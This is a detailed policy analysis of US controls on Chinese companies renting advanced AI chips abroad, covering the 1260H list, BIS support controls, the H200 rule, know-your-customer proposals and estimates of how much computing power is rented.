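The Section 1260H list, named after a clause in the 2021 defence budget law, is the one politicians most often cite as a register of China's military companies. It grew from 134 entities in 2025 to 188 in June 2026 (Takshashila Institution, *An Updated 1260H List*). The law behind it only requires the Pentagon to publish names (DLA Piper, 2026). Congress later added a ban on direct Pentagon contracts with listed companies, which took effect on 30 June 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb, *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms*, 2026), and a ban on buying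 their products through third parties, which takes effect in 2027.

A 1260H listing can affect exports indirectly. Holland & Knight (2026) warn that suppliers to a listed company face more risk under the military end-user rules, and that the Treasury becomes more likely to add the company to its investment list. A cautious cloud provider would treat a listing as a warning sign, but the listing does not itself require the provider to refuse service.

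The 1260H list has a gap as a tool for screening customers, because it covers only companies that operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. In June the Pentagon removed ten entities because they did not operate there, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). A PLA laboratory that has never done business in America would not qualify for the list, even though it is the kind of customer the narrow position is meant to stop.

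### Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent

All three companies are on the Section 1260H list. The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025, and Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives a sentence or two of reasons for each.

In its notice, the Pentagon describes Alibaba as "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that holds the Chinese state's shares in companies, and as a contributor to military-civil fusion because of an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It gives the same two reasons for Baidu. MIIT regulates China's telecoms and internet industries and oversees the agency that manages the defence industry. An affiliation with it could therefore mean a weapons project or an internet company's ordinary dealings with its regulator, and the Pentagon does not specify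 which in the notice. The only reason it gives for Tencent is that the company is "indirectly affiliated" with the PLA.

The timing of the June listings has added to suspicion that diplomacy affects who is on the list. Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon first published Alibaba's and Baidu's names on 13 February 2026, two months before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi, and withdrew them within minutes without explanation.

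Alibaba denies any military ties and sued in June. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California gave the company a partial victory on 26 October. The judge barred the government from refusing Pentagon contracts to companies because they do business with Alibaba's lobbyists. The order did not take Alibaba off the blacklist, and the court will decide separately whether to remove it.

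Other companies have challenged the listings themselves. In August an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the case of the drone maker DJI, which the lower court had decided using only the unclassified record, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (2026). The same month, the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec won a preliminary injunction against its listing. The rulings do not settle whether either company helps the PLA, but they show that a brief, mostly classified justification is hard to defend in court. That is a problem for a policy that appeals partly because it is easy to defend.

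The scope of a narrow restriction also depends on which list it uses. If providers had to refuse everyone on the 1260H list, Tencent would lose access to the 15,000 B200s it rents in Japan, and Alibaba would lose access to the Southeast Asian data centers where, Tan reports, it has trained its latest language models. Because these companies are among the largest Chinese customers in the market, a ban covering 188 entities could remove much of the trade that supporters of a narrow restriction hope to preserve, while leaving thousands of small companies free to rent. Restricting only customers with a known PLA contract or a military research role would block far less trade.

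### How existing controls could already reach a cloud provider

The military-intelligence controls are the main exception to the rule that renting out a computer falls outside the EAR. In 2021 BIS extended its existing limit on US persons' services to weapons programmes to cover foreign military intelligence. "Support" now includes performing any contract or service that the US person knows may assist a military-intelligence user. Support does not have to involve a shipment, so the location of the chips does not matter.

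On 13 May 2025, as the Trump administration announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS explained how these controls apply to AI. In its policy statement, which it called an update to its earlier advisory opinions, BIS (2025) found that training AI models on advanced chips has the potential to enable military-intelligence and mass-destruction weapons uses in China and other D:5 countries. It then described three situations in which a company may need a licence, if it knows that the resulting model will serve such a use:

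- A seller supplies advanced chips to a provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
- A provider that already has the chips turns them over to training of that kind, which counts as a transfer because the use or user has changed.
- A US person provides any support or service that may assist the training.

Suppose an American company rents 500 H100s in Virginia to a Shanghai firm that analyses satellite images. The November rule does not apply, because the chips never leave the country and their number is below its threshold anyway. The support control could still apply, because the provider is a US person and the lease is a contract to perform a service. The provider needs a licence if it knows that the firm is training a model for the PLA's intelligence bureau, but not if it believes, with no reason for doubt, that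 the firm works for insurers.

The support control would not cover a Japanese provider with no American staff. The provider and whoever sold it its chips could still need licences, because the chips are subject to the EAR.

Whether the control applies depends on what the provider knows, and the policy statement warns companies not to "self-blind" by avoiding the facts. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* argues that the statement puts providers on notice that Chinese customers may be training models for military intelligence, which could help BIS attribute knowledge to them later. That would make the control considerably wider in practice. Under the statement, a customer's head office in China does not by itself trigger a licence requirement, but it might oblige the provider to ask what the model is for.

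The statement also warns that BIS may put a foreign company on the Entity List, without proof of a violation, for training on behalf of a Chinese company models that "could support" military-intelligence uses. A provider in Kuala Lumpur that depends on American chips has to take this threat seriously, even if it has broken no rule.

However, the existing controls leave a large gap in restricting military customers, because military intelligence is only one part of the PLA. A naval unit that trains a model to schedule ship repairs is a military user but not an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation, so the support control does not clearly cover a provider that helps it. Although the policy statement discusses only training, the underlying control on support does not distinguish between training a model and running one. A provider that knowingly ran a finished model for the PLA's intelligence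 bureau would therefore still need a licence.

The government has since applied the military-intelligence controls far beyond the narrow group of users they were written for, without changing their text. According to IAPS, the Commerce Secretary relied on them in a letter telling Anthropic, the American AI developer, that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. IAPS is unsure whether the letter covered remote use of the models, but Anthropic shut off access as if it did.

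### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

The United States has already tried something close to the narrow position for chips that Chinese companies want to buy. A January 2026 rule opened exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 performs calculations as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The rule caps both memory bandwidth and TPP, and it limits exports of each chip model to half the computing power that the seller has shipped to American customers in that model.

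To qualify, the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence uses or users. The chips also may not be used for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work, or go to anyone on the Entity List. The exporter must give the same assurance about remote access, so a Chinese cloud company that buys H200s may not rent them to a PLA institute.

BIS added several conditions to support this promise:

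- The buyer must describe how it checks its customers' identities, and the exporter must pass the description to BIS.
- The exporter must list the customers who will rent the chips as raw machines, if they are located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places.
- A buyer that rents out raw machines must not give a prohibited party access to any algorithm trained on the chips, even indirectly.
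- Such a buyer, or its customer, must not pass on model weights trained on the chips to a user that the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

The conditions on algorithms and weights are aimed at civilian companies that might give a trained model to the army, but they may be unworkable for many Chinese developers. Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download the weights of many of their models. Read literally, the conditions would require a developer that rented H200s from a Chinese cloud company to get BIS's permission before doing this, because it could not name every future user.

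The rule does not mention the 1260H list, so Tencent could qualify to buy H200s if BIS accepted that it was not a military end user, even though the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company. But if Tencent's subsidiary in Singapore sought the chips, BIS would still start from a presumption of denial. Supporters of narrow restrictions can cite the rule as proof that the government trusts some Chinese buyers to keep the PLA out. However, BIS would have to verify those buyers' promises inside China, and the rule specifies only that BIS will use "any methods it deems appropriate".

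### Military-civil fusion

The main objection to restricting only military-linked customers is that military-civil fusion may leave no clear line between civilian and military customers in China. Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Communist Party created a commission under him to direct it. Under the policy, the PLA opens contracts to private companies, local governments set up special industrial zones, and universities run laboratories for the defence industry. A 2017 national intelligence law also requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work.

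If China's military-civil fusion policy works as written, refusing only today's military customers accomplishes little. *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, describes the 1260H list as naming companies that support fusion. On this view, the addition of Alibaba and Baidu confirms that the largest commercial companies are part of the system.

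The Pentagon's stated reasons for listing companies give only mixed support to that conclusion. Geosun, a company on the list, holds a licence for military production, which is direct evidence of defence work. The solar manufacturer JA Solar is listed because of two government awards, "Little Giant" and "Single Champion", that the Pentagon ties to military industrial planning. China has given the Little Giant title, meant for promising specialised manufacturers, to more than 10,000 companies. The title shows that the state favours a company, but is weak evidence that the company supplies the armed forces.

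Contract records are better evidence of how fusion works in practice. In 2025 Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the PLA's AI contracts in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. They found that state-owned defence groups and their research institutes remained leading suppliers, but that private companies and civilian universities were also winning contracts. These contracts show that fusion is happening, but they involve organisations that chose to bid for military work. They do not show that an ordinary company's models reach the PLA without a contract. Secret contracts and informal transfers would not appear in public records.

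Defenders of narrow lists can use this evidence in their reply. If fusion operates largely through contracts, laboratories and licences, the government can use those ties to identify the companies involved and restrict them. The Entity List's legal test already covers an organisation that poses a significant risk of future harm, so BIS can act before the organisation has a PLA contract. The January rule adds a way to restrict the trained model as well as the customer.

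They can also point out that refusing to rent chips to a harmless start-up does not stop the PLA from downloading a good model that someone else has published. But Chinese developers train some of those models on rented chips, so a broad restriction might make the next ones worse.

The reply is least convincing on timing. The Pentagon has to update the 1260H list only once a year, while a customer with a large cluster can train a model in 90 days. BIS can add to the Entity List at any time, but it first needs evidence and the agreement of other departments. A newly formed company with no record could finish training a model before anyone had a reason to list it. Auditing every large renter, as Tan suggests, would catch some of these companies earlier, but it would also mean examining civilian customers whom a purely list-based policy would leave alone.

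## The case for keeping rental open under supervision

Supporters of supervised rental would let most Chinese companies keep renting American chips, but would require providers to check who their customers are and how much computing power they use. They argue that the United States has more control over a company that rents chips than over one that owns them, and that a ban would give up this control.

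Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Janet Egan, then at Harvard, made this case in an October paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). That December, they sent BIS a comment, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), in reply to its question about cloud access.

### How renting compares with selling

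Once a chip has gone to China, Egan and Heim argue, the United States can neither get it back nor control its use. A few chips would not worry them, but a buyer can collect chips from many small sales into a powerful cluster without American officials knowing. A renter has computing power only for as long as the provider supplies it. The provider already measures each customer's use in order to bill for it, and can stop the service at any time. In their comment to BIS, Heim and Egan compare the two on four points:

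| What a government may want to control | Sold chips | Rented computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries have access | It controls the first destination but has no direct control over resale | Providers can refuse customers by location or jurisdiction, if they check them well enough |
| Who uses the chips | It controls only the first sale | Providers can keep verifying identities and refuse anyone who fails |
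| What the chips are used for | It has no control after the sale | Providers can see how much a customer computes, which hints at the size and risk of the project |
| Changing or ending access | It has no means of doing so after export | Providers can restrict or stop access at any time |

Heim and Egan warned that under a blanket ban, American providers would lose business, Chinese demand would move to countries with looser rules, and China would have more reason to make its own chips. In May 2023, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had already advised against controlling cloud access for everyone in China, because such controls did not appear feasible and might do harm.

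The powers in the right-hand column belong to the provider, and the US government can use them only if the provider complies. The government can give orders to Amazon or Microsoft. But once a Malaysian company has bought Nvidia chips to rent out, American officials can block further sales to it but cannot switch off the chips it already has. The case for renting over selling is therefore much stronger for American providers than for the foreign ones that serve much of the Chinese market.

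The column for sold chips is also slightly out of date, because the January 2026 rule on H200 sales gives BIS some control, at least on paper, over what buyers do after the sale.

Days after President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China, RAND published *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), which adds a commercial argument for rental. If an American cloud company buys the chips and rents them to Chinese customers, American companies earn money from both the sale and the rental. RAND also argues that a renter would find it much harder than an owner to pass computing power on to someone the seller had not approved.

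### The proposal to check large customers

The supervision would be know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which American banks already use to detect money laundering. In Egan and Heim's version, a provider uses the chip-hours on a customer's order or bill to calculate how many arithmetic operations the customer could perform. A customer on course to exceed a set number must prove its registration and name its directors and beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it.

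The provider checks these details against government registries. It also asks in broad terms what the computing is for, checks anyone the customer sublets to, and monitors for use that does not fit the stated purpose. It reports high-risk customers to the government. Signs of risk include presence on the Entity List, unclear funding sources, heavy data traffic with a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than the leading models need. For customers who buy a little at a time, the provider sets warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and it cuts off anyone who reaches the threshold without having passed the checks.

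Egan and Heim also propose that BIS require a licence before a provider supplies more computing than the threshold to a company on the Entity List. Their proposal overlaps with a ban on military-linked customers but is looser in one respect, because a listed missile institute could still rent up to the threshold without a licence. Other Chinese companies could rent as much as they liked, subject to the checks.

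In October 2023 Heim and Egan suggested a threshold near the computation used to train GPT-4. By December they had endorsed a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which President Biden had just adopted in an executive order that included a reporting scheme for cloud providers. They calculated that a training run of that size would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, and would cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. Fewer than a dozen developers worked at that scale, so the checks would be cheap to run, and a provider would be unlikely to overlook such a large customer.

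That threshold now looks far too high. If INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Indonesia perform like B200s, they would do about 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year at 40% utilisation, so a company could rent them on a one-year lease without facing any checks. Yet they could do as much computation as DeepSeek V3's training run in about three weeks. The limit in the November rule, 757 H100s, is less than a sixtieth the size of the cluster that Heim and Egan had in mind.

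The October paper says that more efficient training methods might justify a lower threshold, and it calls for regular reviews. But a lower threshold would cover many more customers, making the scheme more expensive and therefore less attractive.

Heim and Egan would have American providers tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing power they had contracted to customers below the threshold in each region. A jump in small Chinese rentals might mean that a developer was splitting a large project to avoid the checks. Providers would also compare their lists of customers close to the threshold, using a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which shows two companies only the names they have in common. But a developer with 757 H100s could complete a model like V3 in about five months, between one report and the next.

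### Whether anyone would cut off access in time

A provider can withdraw access only after someone has noticed a reason to. In the 60-day training run that Heim and Egan describe, a customer working at a steady pace would trigger the 80% warning on day 48, when its model was nearly finished. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training in case of a crash, and a customer can download them during the run. Cutting off access on day 49 would prevent the last fifth of the training and any later project on the same chips, but the customer would keep the copies it had already downloaded.

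Egan and Heim offer a partial answer. In 2023, anyone who wanted more than about 512 advanced chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which could check the customer before granting access. This is a sensible point, but it relies mostly on the initial check and much less on the ability to cut off access later. Like a list of military companies, an initial check cannot catch a civilian developer that gives its model to the PLA afterwards.

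The power to withdraw access is worth more against inference, but the 2023 proposal mostly leaves inference aside and concentrates on training.

Noticing misuse also depends on providers looking for it. Tan writes that providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they technically could. Egan and Heim accept that confidentiality terms stop providers from examining a customer's work in detail, and that some services make inspection technically impossible. They propose relying on chip-hours and the type of cluster a customer orders, and hope researchers will find better signals.

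American law also required little supervision when rental was open. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), an article in Issues in Science and Technology by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues for ending China's access to American computing power. It says cloud providers are under "no binding obligation" to check who their customers are or to tell officials what they find. Providers probably know something about their largest customers, but the article calls this "informal awareness". The case for open rental under supervision therefore depends on the government setting up that supervision.

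### What American intelligence agencies might learn

The US government, as well as cloud providers, may be able to supervise rental. Tan suggests that Chinese use of American clouds may help US intelligence agencies monitor Chinese AI developers, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad.

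The main provision is Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 and has to renew every few years. It allows the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to authorise surveillance of foreigners outside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. A special court reviews the procedures but does not approve each target. The government can then order communications providers to help. The statute's definition of these providers includes companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public, which seems to cover a company that rents out H100s. In principle, then, an agency could obtain a Chinese developer's code, data or weights from servers in Virginia without the developer finding out.

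These orders bind companies within American jurisdiction. They probably extend to a data center that Microsoft runs in Malaysia, since Microsoft controls the data there, but a Malaysian operator with no American business has no duty to obey them. The agencies could still try to break into that operator's systems or ask the host government for help. But they can also try to break into data centers in China, so they gain less when Chinese customers rent from a foreign operator than when they rent from an American one.

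The customers American officials most want to monitor may also be the most careful to avoid it. Chinese companies already do most of their renting outside the United States, perhaps for this reason, and a PLA supplier has a strong motive to do the same. Commercial developers may be less cautious, and officials could still learn from their work how quickly Chinese AI is improving. Tan calls the value of this intelligence an open question, and outsiders are unlikely to be able to answer it.

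On this view, the gap that the November rule left inside the United States has some merit because it may push Chinese customers to rent there, where American agencies can see most. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* recommends a similar arrangement for foreign customers in general, who would rent chips in American data centers from abroad.

### Keeping the restriction in reserve

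Tan also makes a bargaining argument. The United States could stop cloud access quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but it "can pull this lever only once". Acting too early would trade a threat that might be worth more later for a small gain now, and would invite retaliation.

The history of export controls suggests that "only once" is too strong. Tan recounts that the Trump administration suspended newly expanded controls partly in exchange for continued access to Chinese rare earth minerals, so Washington got something for a restriction it had already imposed. The argument is stronger for Chinese companies that respond to a ban by rebuilding their work around domestic chips, since they may not return when it ends.

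Some supporters of restriction argue that if Chinese companies cannot rent the best chips, they will be more eager for licences to buy slightly weaker ones, and American negotiators can ask for more in return. Tan adds that RASA could serve as a threat even if BIS never wrote a rule under it.

RAND sees rental contracts as a source of leverage because each renewal is a chance to negotiate, whereas a Chinese owner needs new chips only every three or four years. This holds for short leases, but much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia is under long contracts that come up for renewal less often than an owner replaces its chips. The US government is also not a party to the rental contracts, so it can influence them only through licensing.

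The November rule has already carried out part of the threat to restrict access. The remaining leverage is BIS's discretion over individual licences and the possibility of restricting rentals inside the United States.

### Nvidia's argument about American technology

Nvidia argues, in Tan's summary, that broad access to American computing power ties foreign developers to American technology. Much of this dependence comes from software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's own set of tools, and a team that has spent years writing for CUDA must redo some of that work to use chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. The team has little reason to switch while it can get Nvidia chips. Egan and Heim accepted a version of this argument in 2023, writing that easy access could leave AI developers more reliant on American software and less inclined to build their own.

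People more often make this argument about chip sales. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips will push it to develop its own more effectively. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the question and is investigating its own compliance with export controls. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump urged the company to continue that inquiry when its board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November 2026. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

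Critics doubt that Chinese developers will stay tied to American technology. CNAS (2025) compares a chip to a generator, which the owner can later replace or combine with other sources of power, and argues that Chinese developers can use CUDA now and add domestic software later. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, points out that Huawei is investing in ways to make CUDA work with other companies' chips. AI Frontiers predicts that selling more chips to China would help Nvidia but create stronger competitors for American companies that make models and applications.

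These objections are weaker against rental than against sales. CNAS contrasts the generator with a power company, which keeps control of the supply and the price, and a cloud provider is much more like the power company. Just Security itself prefers renting to selling. But the objections about software and competition apply to rental too. A renter can rewrite its code for Huawei's chips as easily as an owner can, and the model weights it downloads will run on other hardware once engineers have adapted the surrounding software. A Chinese company that trains a better model on rented chips also still competes with American developers.

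### What providers were entitled to expect

Providers can also complain that the government is changing the terms on which they built their businesses. BIS told them in January 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and for almost eighteen years they could sign contracts and finance data centers on that understanding. A company that borrowed to build for a Chinese tenant with a seven-year contract would lose a great deal if it could no longer serve that tenant.

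Providers had some warning, however, because BIS had tied its letters to particular facts and updated them in May 2025. Fairness to providers is a good reason to give them time to adjust, but a weaker reason never to restrict rental. The 90 days that BIS allowed for existing services is short compared with a seven-year lease.

### What Heim and Egan have written since

Egan and Heim still seem to prefer renting chips to selling them. CNAS's *Sharper* (2025) lists RAND's article in a group of three commentaries by five analysts, including Egan and Heim, and the article repeats their points about shutting off access and checking customers for military ties. Egan had joined CNAS by the time she wrote *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). According to CNAS, she argues there that keeping or even expanding controls on chip exports could be a major part of preserving the American lead in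 AI. In January 2026, she told TaiwanPlus (2026), in *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage*, that preventing military use of advanced chips was "virtually impossible".

Heim and Egan's 2023 case for open rental was conditional. They opposed a countrywide restriction "at this stage" because models had not yet proved dangerous enough to warrant one, and they wanted the government to extend the limits beyond the Entity List once the risks became significant. Someone who shares BIS's present view of those risks could accept everything they wrote in 2023 and still support the November rule.

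## How much computing power Chinese companies rent, and what reaches the military

Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted that BIS did not quantify the computing power involved when it announced the remote access rule. The big providers also keep their customer lists private. Independent analysts' estimates, based on press reports and chip sales, range from about 600,000 H100-equivalents to a theoretical ceiling of 9 million. It is harder to tell how much of this computing power helps the PLA, because the public evidence consists mainly of procurement notices and statements by American officials.

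### The largest known deals

ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, is planning the biggest rental that reporters have described in detail. It is working with a Southeast Asian provider called Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia, holding roughly 36,000 B200 chips. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the plan, citing people familiar with the matter. Reuters repeated the report in *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* but could not immediately verify it.

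Aolani would own and operate the machines. It has been leasing H100s to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, but it currently runs about $100 million worth of hardware, and the new cluster would cost about $2.5 billion. It is not clear who is paying for the expansion, according to Tom's Hardware. The money could come from a tenant's rent. Tencent agreed to pay $80,000 a chip in Japan, and Aolani's hardware would cost about $69,000 a chip, so rent at Tencent's rate could cover the machines, though perhaps not the building and the electricity.

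ByteDance wants the cluster to do research and development outside China and to serve customers around the world, according to The Decoder. That is plausible, because ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Those plans would not stop ByteDance from developing a model in Malaysia and using it in China.

The table compares the known deals with the remote access rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. It assumes that INF Tech's Blackwell chips perform like B200s.

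| Customer | Location | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of threshold | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 1,296 million | 108 | Planned |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 | Agreed in December 2025 |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | 7,000 B200s | 252 million | 21 | Under consideration |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 | Installed |

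Even the smallest of these is well over the cutoff. The largest, with 36,000 chips, would be a serious training cluster. If all its chips worked together at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, in about five weeks. They could match the computation used to train DeepSeek V3 in about a day and a half.

Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

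### From known deals to a total

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an article for the newsletter The Substrate, sets a lower and an upper bound. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers sold between 2022 and the end of 2025, a figure from the research organisation Epoch AI. King first takes away chips sold to China and to companies that do not rent computing power to others, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American AI developers use leaves about 11 million. After sorting through Nvidia's remaining customers, King arrives at about 9 million. In millions:

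20 − 4 − 5 − 2 = 9

The upper bound of 9 million counts everything on the world market that a Chinese company could in principle rent. Chinese companies could be renting that much only if every other cloud customer in the world rented nothing. King does not think the upper bound is close to the truth and considers the lower bound of 670,000 more likely, provided the press reports behind it are accurate.

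King's lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents comes from rentals that journalists have reported. The four deals in the table add up to about 137,000, a fifth of that figure, so most of it must come from other clusters. One may be a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. If King's figure includes planned clusters like the Aolani one, Chinese companies could be using less than 670,000 today.

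In the ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria used a simulation to reach a higher figure. Zakaria gave each known or suspected foreign cluster a range of possible sizes. The range was narrow for INF Tech, whose chip count reporters had confirmed, and widest for the Johor cluster. Zakaria added ranges for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The simulation repeatedly drew a random value from every range and combined the values. The middle result was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

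King correctly cites this as a similar estimate, but both analysts rely heavily on the same news reports, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent measurements would be. The multiplier is also a guess about how much the reporters missed, which cannot be determined from their reports.

### How rental compares with China's own chips

Zakaria's rental figure is one part of a count of all the AI computing power available to Chinese organisations:

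| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Foreign chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

On these numbers, rental is the largest single source, adding 56% to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. King calculates higher percentages: 670,000 would add over 60% to China's computing power, and ChinaTalk's million would add at least 80%. Those figures imply that China has only 1.1 to 1.3 million of its own, which is about what Epoch AI counts as legally imported or made in China. Smuggled chips therefore seem to account for most of the difference between the two sets of percentages.

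The unit also understates the value of renting, because it counts many slow chips as equal to a few fast ones, even though the fast ones are better for training a large model. Zakaria points out that the Southeast Asian clusters contain leading-edge chips, which are scarce in China.

Zakaria nevertheless doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This objection is probably wrong for a large cluster on one site. The delays that slow training are those between chips in the cluster, which do not depend on the distance from Johor to Beijing.

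A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, approached the total from the demand side without seeing Zakaria's number. In the companion article for ChinaTalk, Corvino estimated how many H100-equivalents would have to run continuously to answer every query, rank every video and serve every business customer of China's AI industry. The answer was 237,000. Corvino assumed that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, added a pool of chips for training, and then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are at work at any moment:

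237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The close match with Zakaria's total is weak evidence about rental, because Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step. At 10% the total is 5.6 million, and at 30% it is 1.9 million, which is almost exactly what Zakaria counts inside China without any rental. The last step may also count some idle time twice, since the 55% already allows for chips that sit idle overnight.

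Smuggling is easier to investigate than rental because it is a crime and leaves court records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with 90% confidence that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This figure combines two separate estimates. The first totals the chips reported in indictments and news investigations as missing on the way to legitimate buyers, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles.

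ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling is about a third lower than Epoch AI's, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the 2025 chips were powerful Blackwell models. New evidence could change both estimates substantially. Zakaria's estimate for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, after prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. A single leaked contract could change an estimate of rental by as much.

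### What the estimates cannot see

Cloud providers know how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies, but the four major American ones would not tell Zakaria what share of their capacity serves customers headquartered in China. Even less is known about the "neoclouds", smaller providers that specialise in AI chips. Zakaria had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing them for capacity, but could not find out how many of the providers agreed.

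Satellite images of a data center don't show who its tenants are. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a campus in Johor that grew from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 584,000 by October 2026. Epoch AI estimates the capacity from cooling equipment, company statements and drone pictures, and lists the owner of the chips as unknown. The campus has nearly as much computing power as King's lower bound for all Chinese rentals worldwide. The estimates from early 2026 are already far too low if Chinese companies use most of it, but may still be about right if they use none.

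Standard comparisons of national computing power leave out rentals. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a later count from customs records, which found that about 10% has ended up in China since 2022. The first figure is based on who owns the chips and the second on where they are, so neither includes a chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia in China's share.

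Contracts also don't always identify who uses the chips. Epoch AI found from job advertisements that Chinese start-ups rent computing power from Alibaba and ByteDance. Those two companies themselves rent abroad, so a cluster rented in Alibaba's name might be training another company's model.

The totals help estimate the size of the gap that the November rule left inside the United States. If ChinaTalk's estimate of a million H100-equivalents is right, and American data centers supply 13% of China's remote access, Chinese customers use about 133,000 H100-equivalents in the United States. That is about 175 times the threshold for a data center abroad. But the growth is likely to come in Southeast Asia. Tan's Carnegie Endowment article puts American cloud companies' investment in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion.

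### What military-linked institutions buy and rent

None of these estimates gives a separate figure for the PLA. Corvino grouped military-related work with government surveillance and industrial systems, and estimated that together they used 45,000 H100-equivalents. Corvino had the least confidence in this estimate, because military use of AI "leaves essentially no public trace". But public bodies in China publish many of their purchases, and journalists have searched those records for foreign chips.

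In August 2024 VOA carried the first large search of tender documents, a Reuters review that dealt mostly with renting. It covered more than 50 documents from the previous year and found at least 11 state-linked organisations seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services (AWS), which they accessed through Chinese intermediaries, according to Verdict. Amazon told Reuters that it complies with American law.

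"State-linked" in that review did not mean military, and the organisations that Data Center Dynamics names include a carmaker, a communications college and a national center for chip-design software. The sums were also small. Shenzhen University, for example, paid about $28,000 for access to A100s and H100s. At $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan used in 2023, that amount would rent one eight-chip server for about a month.

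A tender also shows only that someone wanted to buy. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute on the list, announced that it would buy AWS services for its language model but told Reuters it never did.

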